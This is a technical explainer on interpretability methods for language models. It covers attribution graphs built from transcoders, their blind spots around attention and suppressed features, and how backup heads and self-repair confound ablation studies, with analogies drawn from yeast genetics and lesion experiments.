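A transcoder approximates an MLP block with a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP block and of every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the approximate block output $\hat y^\ell$ are

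$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimises the error in $\hat y^\ell$ plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token.

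Transcoders only roughly approximate the MLP blocks they replace. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP blocks in an 18-layer research model with transcoder features, its top prediction matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that replacing a model's MLP blocks with transcoders changes its output distribution substantially more than keeping only a sparse selection of the model's own neurons.

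For any one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make the match exact. They add the transcoder's errors back as constants, and they freeze both the attention weights and the divisors in the normalisation steps at their values from an ordinary run. The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the errors and the likeliest output tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

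$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every route from the output of $s$ to the input of $t$ through the residual stream and the output-value parts of attention heads. A route through one head includes that head's attention weight as a fixed multiplier.

Freezing makes everything between two features linear, so the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. Without freezing, there would be no unique way to divide the credit for a feature's activity among its sources.

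### Cutting the graph down

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of rescaled edges, the total influence along paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

A node's importance score is its influence on the output tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The default settings keep the highest-ranked nodes that together account for about 80% of this influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

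The influence score measures importance better than DLA does. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on 20 prompts and found that the score predicted the change in the output better than a feature's direct edge to the output did. Because the score uses absolute values, an active feature with a strong inhibitory effect also keeps its place.

### A missing route is different from a weak one

In the toy network at the beginning, a gate with state $\sigma(z)$ controls ten carriers. Suppose the carriers are attention heads and the gate moves their attention onto a token. An attribution graph holds the attention weight constant at 0.9997, so $z$ has exactly zero effect on the carriers in the graph, even though shutting the gate would remove nearly all of the output.

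Attribution patching also missed this gate, but only because the gate was saturated. With frozen attention, the estimated effect is zero whatever the starting point or size of the change. Keeping more nodes, which can recover a pruned component, doesn't recover this route because the full graph never contained it. The component that sets $z$ may still appear as a node because of its other effects, such as the 0.05 that the gate writes directly, but it would then seem unimportant.

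Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this happens with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph shows clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but almost no influence from "National". They think "National" acts mainly by changing attention patterns. Such a graph would also leave out the main effect of the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small, which is to alter the queries of later heads.

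Researchers usually check a graph by suppressing some of its features in the original model and seeing whether later features and the output change as the edges predict. Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention patterns fixed here too, so the check can't reveal an effect on attention either. They also point out that the check is almost certain to confirm the direct edges, because it uses the same fixed linear weights as the graph. It mainly tests whether effects over several steps occur as predicted.

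### "Aunt Sally" and a multiple-choice question

When a text mentions visits to Aunt Sally and later breaks off after a second "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". In the attribution graph, strong edges run from features on the earlier "Sally" to features that promote saying "Sally", and to the output. The graph shows which token the model copied but not why the model attended to it. Induction heads attend to that token because it followed the earlier "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues call the result a kind of regression, because researchers using older methods had already worked out this mechanism in small models.

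A knowledgeable reader can fill in the missing step for induction. That is harder when the model is asked what year World War II ended and given the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers "B", and the graph traces this to the token "B" and to a feature that responds to text after "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model selected 1945.

Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to be active on the correct answer to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features are crucial. They presumably mark the correct option so that later heads attend to it, and that step depends on the attention patterns that the method freezes. Ameisen and colleagues report finding many prompts for which this limitation makes the graphs essentially useless.

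### A decisive feature with zero activation

Attribution graphs leave out inactive features because a feature with zero activation has no outgoing edges ($A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$). Suppose a feature promoting "I can't answer" receives +6 from features that are active in any chat and −9 from features that respond to a famous name. Its total input is −3, so its activation is zero. Without the −9, it would be strongly active and the model might decline to answer, but the graph doesn't show this inhibition because the inhibited feature isn't a node.

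In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a circuit of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model responds with an apology and a statement that it has no record of him. In the graph, a group of "can't answer" features produces the apology. Features for chat prompts in general and features for unfamiliar names both activate this group, so declining to answer seems to be the default.

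When asked the same question about Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball", and the "can't answer" features are inactive or less active. Lindsey and colleagues knew about these features from the Batkin prompt, so they could trace their inputs directly. They found that features for known names and for questions with known answers inhibit the "can't answer" features. An ordinary graph for "Basketball" would contain the sports features but wouldn't show why the model answered instead of declining.

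They tested the circuit with several interventions:

- Activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.
- Inhibiting those features in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words that suggest uncertainty, such as "Underspecified".
- Activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt did not make the model decline, contrary to what the circuit would suggest.

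The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activations. Changing these features strongly can therefore control whether the model answers or declines, but they probably account for only part of its normal decision, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge.

The circuit may also explain some false answers. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Several "known answer" and "known name" features were weakly active, presumably because the model recognised his name but couldn't recall a paper by him. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited these features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model declined to answer.

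Earlier work suggests that recognising a name also affects attention. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a small number of learned features, to find directions for known and unknown entities in *Do I Know This Entity?*. Steering along these directions made a chat model refuse questions about known entities or invent facts about unknown ones. Steering also disrupted the attention of later heads that normally move facts about the entity to the end of the prompt. If Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar mechanism, adding the inactive features to its graph would still leave out the effect on attention.

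### Searching for suppressed features

Drawing every inactive feature is impractical when a transcoder has tens of millions of features. Ameisen and colleagues recommend comparing matched prompts, such as those about Batkin and Jordan, and examining the features active in at least one of them. For this, the researcher must guess what kind of prompt would activate the missing feature. They also suggest ablating active features one at a time and recording which inactive ones turn on, which would require less guesswork.

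Combining many prompts doesn't solve the problem automatically. Ameisen and colleagues also score the general connection from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by

$$V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]},$$

where $V_{ij}$ is the direct weight between them and the averages run over a large dataset. The second factor removes connections between features that never occur together, most of which have no effect. But if $i$ inhibits $j$ so strongly that they are never active at the same time, $\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]$ is zero and so is the score. A feature that only partly suppresses its target can score higher than one that silences it completely.

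Attribution graphs can show inhibition when the target feature stays active. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds these graphs for an image-generation model and finds suppressor features, whose negative edges inhibit a competing concept. Switching from one concept to the other requires changing these suppressors as well as the concept's own features. Ranking features by how active they are on the concept's own tokens wouldn't reveal this.

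### Explaining an attention score

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover attention patterns. Their starting point is that a head's attention score, before the softmax, is a product of the residual streams at two positions. Write the stream at the query position, where the head is reading from, and at the key position, which it may attend to, as sums of features:

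$$x_q = \sum_i a_i d_i + r_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j b_j d_j + r_k.$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are activations, $d_i$ is the vector for feature $i$, and $r_q$ and $r_k$ contain the bias and whatever the features fail to capture. Let $W_{QK}$ be the product of the head's query and key matrices, including the usual scaling. The score is then

$$s = x_q W_{QK} x_k^{\mathsf T} = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j \big(d_i W_{QK} d_j^{\mathsf T}\big) + \text{terms with } r_q \text{ or } r_k.$$

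Each term in the double sum shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. Kamath and colleagues call this decomposition QK attribution. It requires some adjustment for normalisation and for models that encode position by rotating queries and keys. With 200 active features at each position, one head has 40,000 feature pairs for every pair of positions.

QK attribution explains why a head attends somewhere, but not which of the many heads matter for a given edge. In an ordinary attribution graph, an edge can span several layers and pass through a different head in each. With 12 heads per layer, five layers offer $13^5 = 371{,}293$ combinations of heads and residual connections, even before counting the positions in between. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. The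 contribution of head $h$ to an edge, its head loading, is then

$$a_s a_t \big(d_s W_{OV}^h d_t^{\mathsf T}\big)\, \alpha^h_{ts},$$

where $\alpha^h_{ts}$ is the attention from the target's position to the source's. A researcher picks an edge, finds the heads with the largest loadings and reads off the feature pairs that drive their attention. The disadvantage is that connections through MLP blocks are no longer linear, so those attributions may be hard to interpret or apply only to the prompt at hand.

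### What the repaired graphs showed

The heads that copy the name in "Aunt Sally" combine a general tendency to attend to names with a match between features for the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues selected the heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of all heads, and removed the aunt-or-uncle features on "Sally" from the attention calculation in those heads alone. The content available for copying stayed the same, but the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They suspect they needed so many heads because others compensate. When they froze the attention of all other heads, fewer than half as many were enough.

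In the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads attend to "correct answer" features, especially when other features indicate that the model is about to answer such a question. Suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C changed the model's answer. It is unclear how the model computes these features because error nodes obscure most of the inputs the features receive from other positions.

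The most informative case is a question about the colour of a banana. The model answers "Yes" when asked if the banana is yellow and "No" when asked if it is red. Both answers trace back to similar features on the word "banana", so these features alone don't explain the difference. The head loadings do, because one set of heads carries the information when the colour fits and another set does when it doesn't. Features for yellow and banana together raise the attention of the first set and lower that of the second, and red has the opposite effect.

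Kamath and colleagues confirmed this by strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature in the queries of these heads, which changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of even one of these heads could also reverse the answer. The same heads seem to check sums, such as whether 18 + 5 is 23.

### Inhibition at positions that the model ignores

Attention is a competition among positions, so a head may attend to one option because something lowered the score of another. Suppose that three options have the scores in the second column below, and that the score of A includes a term of −3 from an inhibitory pair of features:

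| Option | Score | Attention | Score without the −3 | Attention without the −3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 0.11 | 5 | 0.71 |
| B | 4 | 0.79 | 4 | 0.26 |
| C | 2 | 0.11 | 2 | 0.04 |

The head attends to B because of the inhibition at A. QK attribution for B lists only the terms that make up B's score of 4, and these are the same in both cases. The −3 appears in the list for A, which a researcher has little reason to open. Kamath and colleagues found some of these effects by hand but have no automatic way to find the important ones.

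In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that seems to work largely by inhibition. HeadVis is an interactive tool that displays a head's attention across a large dataset and on sentences the researcher writes. In one test sentence, the head attended from "Madrid" to the footballer Messi rather than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. The head apparently avoids items that belong together, so someone who looked only for a link between Madrid and Messi would miss the reason for this attention.

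Luger and colleagues tested this on 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, when one of them was actually foreign. The country's name attended most to the foreign city in 98% of cases, against 20% by chance. The head's query and key matrices cause this pattern. In the residual stream, a country's vector is somewhat similar to those of its own cities, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head's projections, the similarity is −0.47 for its own cities and 0.01 for others.

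The pattern is much less clear in ordinary text. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended strongly from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a", with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had written features for Zambia into the stream at "a". Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia lowered the weight to 0.08, as the theory predicts, but the median for 51 other African countries was only 0.27. Suppression explains the low weight for Zambia, but not the high weight for Ivory Coast. Luger and colleagues regard their account of this head as partial. They also note that they studied one pair of positions at a time, so they would miss any rule that a head carries out through competition among positions.

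HeadVis also changed the description of a head that helps answer multiple-choice questions. None of the examples that activated the head most strongly were multiple-choice questions. The head appears to attend more generally to content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat.

### Finding attention-steering features in the weights

All of these methods start from a prompt. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, instead search the weights for features that could steer attention, whether or not they are active on a particular input. They compute the score $d_i W_{QK} d_j^{\mathsf T}$ for every pair of features at one layer and every head in the next, then apply a softmax as if all the features were competing for attention. This identifies two groups:

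- *Query specialists* direct more than 95% of their simulated attention to ten features in at least one head.
- *Key hubs* receive more than 25% of the attention, on average, from the ten features that attend to them most.

About 54% of features in Gemma-2-9B are query specialists and 6% are key hubs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures are 10% and 0.9%.

To test these predictions, Liu and Deng removed individual features on prompts that activate them strongly. They compared each with a feature outside both groups that was active at the same position and had an output vector of similar length. Removing a query specialist changed the head's attention from that position 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing the matched feature, depending on the model and layer. Removing a key hub changed attention from later tokens 9 to 37 times as much as removing its match.

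These ratios are high partly because the matched features have almost no effect. Removing a key hub typically changed the average attention from later tokens by only about 0.001. The average covers dozens of tokens, so it could hide a large effect on a few of them. But Liu and Deng measured only attention in these tests, so they showed that the features affect attention, but not that this changes what the model writes.

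They also classified features by whether each one promotes or responds to a coherent group of tokens. In most layers of the Gemma models, the features that did so contributed less to attention than the others. A researcher who keeps only features with readable effects on output tokens would therefore tend to discard those that steer attention. In early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, however, features that respond to a coherent group of input tokens contributed more to attention than the others.

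The search can miss things too, because it considers only the next layer and compares each feature with the entire dictionary instead of with the few that are active at the same time. It can also miss a function that the autoencoder has split among several features, since each of them may fall below the thresholds.

### Other repairs and the scores of current graphs

Another approach is to replace attention layers with something easier to interpret, as transcoders do for MLP blocks. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, reports early experiments of this kind. Sparse autoencoders trained on the output of attention layers show what the heads moved, but not why they attended where they did. Multi-token transcoders, whose features move between positions along a weighted mix of the original heads' attention patterns, have the same limitation.

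Jermyn and colleagues found that functions are often spread across attention heads. When they allowed each feature to use only one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. When a function is spread this way, each of its heads could get a low importance score. Their attempt to learn matching pairs of query and key features was less successful. However many features they added, nearly all of the contribution came from about a thousand induction features.

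Researchers can also change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that most attention connections have no effect. In one graph, five heads then accounted for 80% of the attribution score, compared with more than 40 in the original model. Across ten graphs, reaching 90% took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. Inspecting every relevant head becomes far more practical, but the explanation applies to the retrained model, which may route information differently from the original.

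Much of the work on attribution graphs still freezes attention, including *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, says that the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues leave attention routing unexplained. The standard quality scores don't measure this gap. One of them, completeness, measures how much of the influence in a graph comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a completeness score of 0.902 for a transcoder that can divide its active features freely among layers, compared with 0.894 for one that selects them separately within each layer. Frozen attention patterns and suppressed features don't count as errors, so a graph could score 1 while omitting the reason that the model chose "B" or answered the question about Michael Jordan.

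## Backup components and the limits of removing one part at a time

When Kamath and colleagues tried to stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from repeating "Sally", they suspected that other heads were compensating. If researchers measure importance by removing one component at a time, such compensation can make both a component and its replacement look unimportant.

### Backup heads in the name-completion circuit

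The first well-documented backups are the eight heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small, which copy the right name when the three regular name movers are removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this compensation in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

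To check that the backups were responsible, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again but froze the backups at their normal outputs. The lead fell by a further 0.57, only about half of the 1.11 that the backups had added, so something else probably compensated for the frozen backups. The negative name movers are likely candidates, since they suppress "Mary" less when fewer heads predict it.

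### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same phenomenon in a larger model and on a different task. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on another prompt and measured how the direct contributions of the later layers changed. They averaged over 15 replacements because single ones gave noisy results.

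After a layer was removed, the model compensated in two ways. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, which is called the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top token's score, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was also fairly predictable. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit on the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation.

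Wang and colleagues suspected that backups exist because of dropout during training. The Chinchilla model has backups but was trained without dropout, so backups can form without it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would favor the same robustness that dropout does, but they did not test this.

### Self-repair after the loss of one head

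Removing a whole layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead removed single heads and used ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many later heads in several model families showed some.

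Part of it involves no other head or neuron. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides it by a smaller scale, $S'$ instead of $S$, and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else responds,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and removing it lowers the scale by about 2%, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by $0.20 - 0.51 = -0.31$ instead of −0.5, so normalisation alone offsets 38% of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They regard this figure as rough, partly because they had to cap the percentages between 0 and 100.

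Another part comes from neurons that were cancelling some of the head's contribution. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the net loss is 0.3. In Llama-7B, whose last MLP block has 11,008 neurons, a single neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons that compensate most can vary from token to token. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens.

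Self-repair varied widely around these averages. For the same head, the model might repair almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on the next. For some heads with sizeable direct effects, the size of the effect hardly predicted how much the logit changed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain self-repair.

### Larger models repair less

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, asked whether self-repair changes with size. They used six Pythia models, which share the same training data in the same order, and returned to the names task. For any removal, their accounting splits the result exactly:

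$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

$D$ is the direct contribution lost with the removed heads, and $H$ is the loss that reaches the output. The other three terms are repairs. $R$ comes from copy-suppression heads that suppress the answer less, $B$ from all other heads and MLP blocks, and $N$ from normalisation. Removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL, for example, led to repairs totalling 0.97 logits, of which $R$ supplied 0.32 and $B$ 0.51.

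In the Pythia models, they removed enough heads to cost each model about 0.8 logits. They then repeated the test with the responding heads frozen at their normal outputs:

| Model size | Contribution removed | Loss at the output | Loss with backup heads frozen | Loss with copy-suppression heads frozen too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
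| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

Removing these heads slightly increased the right name's lead in the three smaller models. In the three larger ones, 54% to 68% of the loss reached the output. So a removal test would have missed these heads in the 1.4B model but found them in the 2.8B model.

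Gupta and colleagues attribute the trend partly to suppression. Copy-suppression heads normally remove 1.1 logits in the 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model, so the smaller model has more to recover when suppression eases. Suppression can't explain the sharp change in the middle of the table, because the 1B and 1.4B models recovered essentially nothing from easing it. That change came from the other attention heads, whose net response fell from 0.75 logits at 1.4B to 0.09 at 2.8B.

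Larger models still have backups, since freezing them makes the loss worse, but the response is spread across more heads. One head provided at least 90% of the positive response in the 1B model, and it took 34 heads to reach that share in the 12B model. A researcher who tests backups one at a time would probably find the one in the 1B model but could easily miss all 34 in the 12B model. These results come from a single task and from models far smaller than the best current ones, so the trend may not continue.

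### Backups may be responding all along

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that testing only two states, intact and removed, creates the illusion that backup components are idle until something fails. They asked four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether simple factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict.

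Instead of deleting these core neurons, they varied the signal in them on a scale $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the signal is normal, at 0 it doesn't distinguish true from false, and at −1 it has the value from a matching statement with the opposite answer. Within this range, the contribution of a later component $r$ to the verdict was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

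A component with $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1.5$ contributes −0.5 in the intact model, slightly against the verdict, and +1 when the core signal is removed. Someone who saw only these two values might conclude that a backup had switched on, but the component follows the same rule in both cases.

Of 81 neurons and other directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. That ratio isn't representative, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose outputs relate to words for truth and falsehood. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the results at two new values with a median error of 9% of each component's range. The researchers acknowledge that some other smooth curve might fit as well. Still, the fit is decent evidence against a sharp switch. They found the same pattern in seven of the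 ten heads they could test in GPT-2 Small's names circuit.

Gong and colleagues' measurements fit this better than their word "dormant" does. The eight backups they measured already contributed 0.57 logits in the intact model, and they responded more strongly as more name movers were removed.

Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the effect in Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, compared with 30% in Rushing and Nanda's. Much of the difference probably comes from the interventions. Ahmad and colleagues swapped the value of one or two neurons, which changes the length of the residual stream far less than replacing the output of a whole head, as Rushing and Nanda did.

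### Finding a backup in advance

A perfectly idle backup would be undetectable by any score that looks at one component at a time in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that its activation, gradient and ablation effect can all be identical to those of a component that does nothing useful. The way to tell them apart is to remove the main components $\mathcal S$ first and see whose effect grows. Their score for a component $u$ is

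$$\text{comp}_u(\mathcal S) = \mathcal E(u \text{ removed after } \mathcal S) - \mathcal E(u \text{ removed alone}),$$

where $\mathcal E$ measures how much the output distribution changes. A component that is important in both conditions gets a low score, because only the growth counts.

In GPT-2 Small, a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time on this score, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage but did not reveal the backups. Other heads also ranked near the top, but some of these may be backups that nobody had labelled. Freezing the eight highest-ranked heads caused a drop of 0.90 logits, more than freezing the eight documented backups did.

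The method requires already knowing the main components, and it works less well elsewhere. Across twelve tests on four kinds of circuit, its score had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with directly measured repair.

Backups are also not universal. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies circuits that distinguish living from non-living things in four models, removes each circuit, and searches what is left. The second search finds almost nothing in any of the models. This makes a compact backup unlikely, though the search could have missed a widely distributed one. Rushing and Nanda likewise had the impression that models don't repair the loss of induction heads.

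### Sorting connections into AND and OR

In the two-gate toy, noising missed gates that could replace each other, and denoising missed gates that were both needed. Chen and colleagues use this difference to classify the connections in a circuit. They run a search once with each kind of test, then compare:

- Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates.
- Connections found only by denoising belong to OR gates.
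- Connections found by both simply add their effects, and Chen and colleagues call these ADDER gates.

They checked the labels on GPT-2 Small's names task by removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing one connection did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing only one did little damage, and for ADDER gates the damage grew with the second removal. Nearly all the connections into an OR gate came from heads with the same function, as one would expect of interchangeable parts. AND gates usually combined different functions.

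Including the OR connections also made the results more stable. With one search method and circuits of 1,000 connections, two circuits found by noising alone differed in about 90 more connections than two found by the combined method. Without denoising, the search keeps an arbitrary member of each set of interchangeable connections.

We can learn little about the model from the proportions of the three types. Chen and colleagues report that one search method found nearly equal numbers of each. But they match the sizes of the two circuits before comparing them, and when two circuits are the same size, the number of connections found only in the first always equals the number found only in the second. The procedure therefore guarantees equal numbers of AND and OR connections.

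*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that knock out groups of heads to produce particular language impairments, and shows that restoring one head at a time can recover less than restoring the whole group. With a group knocked out, the models answered a median of 4 out of 15 test questions correctly. Restoring the whole group raised the median to 8, while restoring only the best single head raised it to 5.5. No single head was enough to cause the impairment in any of the 50 groups with two or more heads, but this is less informative because the search added a second head only when no single head was enough.

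### Several sets of heads that can do the same task

If a model has many interchangeable parts, repeated searches for a sufficient set should find different sets. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Causal Head Gating* on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They multiplied each attention head's output by an adjustable number between 0 and 1, and trained only these numbers to improve the model's predictions of the answers to a task.

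A useless head's number could end up at any value, so they trained the numbers twice from the same starting point, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. A head is facilitating if its number stays near 1 both times, interfering if it stays near 0 both times, and irrelevant if it moves in the direction of the push each time.

They repeated the whole procedure ten times for each model and task. Across all tasks, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one run, but few had the same role every time. For questions about syntax, only 0.7% to 1.5% of heads were facilitating in all ten runs. For mathematics, the share was 18% to 38%, so mathematics tasks seem to depend more on particular heads.

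Some of this variation could be noise in the training, since a head with a one-in-six chance of selection in each run would have about an 84% chance of being selected at least once in ten runs. But selection was not entirely random. About a quarter of heads were facilitating in a typical run on syntax. If each run had picked them at random, about 95% of heads would have been facilitating at least once, but only 68% to 73% were. The models seem to have a large pool of partly interchangeable heads, while roughly 30% of heads never help.

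The syntax results also show that a head's role depends on the other heads. In the smallest model, 72% of heads were facilitating in at least one run and 57% were interfering in at least one run. These add up to 129%, so at least 29% of heads received both labels. A single importance score for such a head would average over cases where it helps and cases where it does harm.

### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

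Game theory has a standard way to take that average. Let $v(T)$ be the output when only the components in set $T$ work normally. The Shapley value of component $i$ is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the $n$ components could join:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all components. For the two gates in the toy network, the outputs are approximately:

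| Gates working | Either suffices | Both needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| One | 10.05 | 0.05 |
| Both | 10.10 | 10.10 |

There are two possible orders, so when either gate suffices (OR), each gets $\tfrac12(10.05 + 0.05) = 5.05$. When both are needed (AND), each gets $\tfrac12(0.05 + 10.05) = 5.05$. The Shapley value credits both gates in the OR case, where removing one at a time credits neither. But because it is the same in both cases, it can't be used to tell whether disabling one gate would stop the behaviour. It also shrinks as the number of copies grows. Ten interchangeable gates would get about 1 each, no more than the score for removing an ordinary carrier from the original toy.

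An exact calculation is impractical because it needs the output for every subset of heads. There are 67 million subsets for the 26 heads of the names circuit and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ for all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. Researchers sample random orders instead. Ghorbani and Zou did this for image classifiers in *Neuron Shapley* (2020) and found that removing the 30 highest-scoring filters destroyed the accuracy of a large network.

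### Knockouts in yeast

Geneticists faced these problems long before anyone ablated a language model. Giaever, Chu and colleagues (*Functional Profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae Genome*, 2002) deleted nearly every gene in baker's yeast, one at a time, and found that only about 19% were essential for growth in a rich medium.

Double knockouts reveal some of what this misses. If deleting gene $a$ reduces growth to a fraction $f_a$ of normal and deleting $b$ reduces it to $f_b$, two unrelated genes should together give about $f_a f_b$. The genetic interaction is the departure from this:

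$$\varepsilon = f_{ab} - f_a f_b.$$

Two gene deletions that each leave 90% of normal growth should together leave 81%. If they leave 30%, $\varepsilon$ is 0.30 − 0.81 = −0.51, and each gene was probably compensating for the loss of the other. For *A Global Genetic Interaction Network Maps a Wiring Diagram of Cellular Function* (2016), Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues made more than 23 million double mutants and found about 550,000 negative interactions, or 2.4% of the pairs, and about 350,000 positive ones. There are many redundant pairs, but they are such a small share of the total that a researcher who tested a few pairs would probably find none.

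A deletion can be harmless even without a backup, if the test conditions don't require the deleted part. In *The Chemical Genomic Portrait of Yeast*, Hillenmeyer, Fung and colleagues (2008) grew yeast strains with single-gene deletions in hundreds of chemical conditions, and 97% of the deletions affected growth in at least one. Many of the genes had seemed dispensable because yeast doesn't need them in a rich medium. A component of a language model can likewise seem dispensable if researchers test it only on prompts that don't require it.

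### Lesions and protein networks

Brain lesions can interact in the opposite way, with a second injury undoing the effect of the first. In *Removal of Two Halves Restores the Whole*, Lomber and Payne (1996) temporarily disabled a region on one side of cats' brains by cooling it. The cats then ignored objects on the opposite side. Cooling the matching region on the other side as well made the cats respond to those objects again.

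Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) proposed Shapley values for such data in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*. In an idealised version of the cat experiment, the cat notices an object on its left unless the right region alone is disabled. The right region gets a value of $+\tfrac12$ and the left region $-\tfrac12$. The negative value correctly marks the left region as inhibitory, even though the cat still notices the object when only that region is disabled. The main difficulty is obtaining the data, since injuries don't occur in every combination. Brains also reorganise after damage, whereas a language model's weights stay fixed during an ablation.

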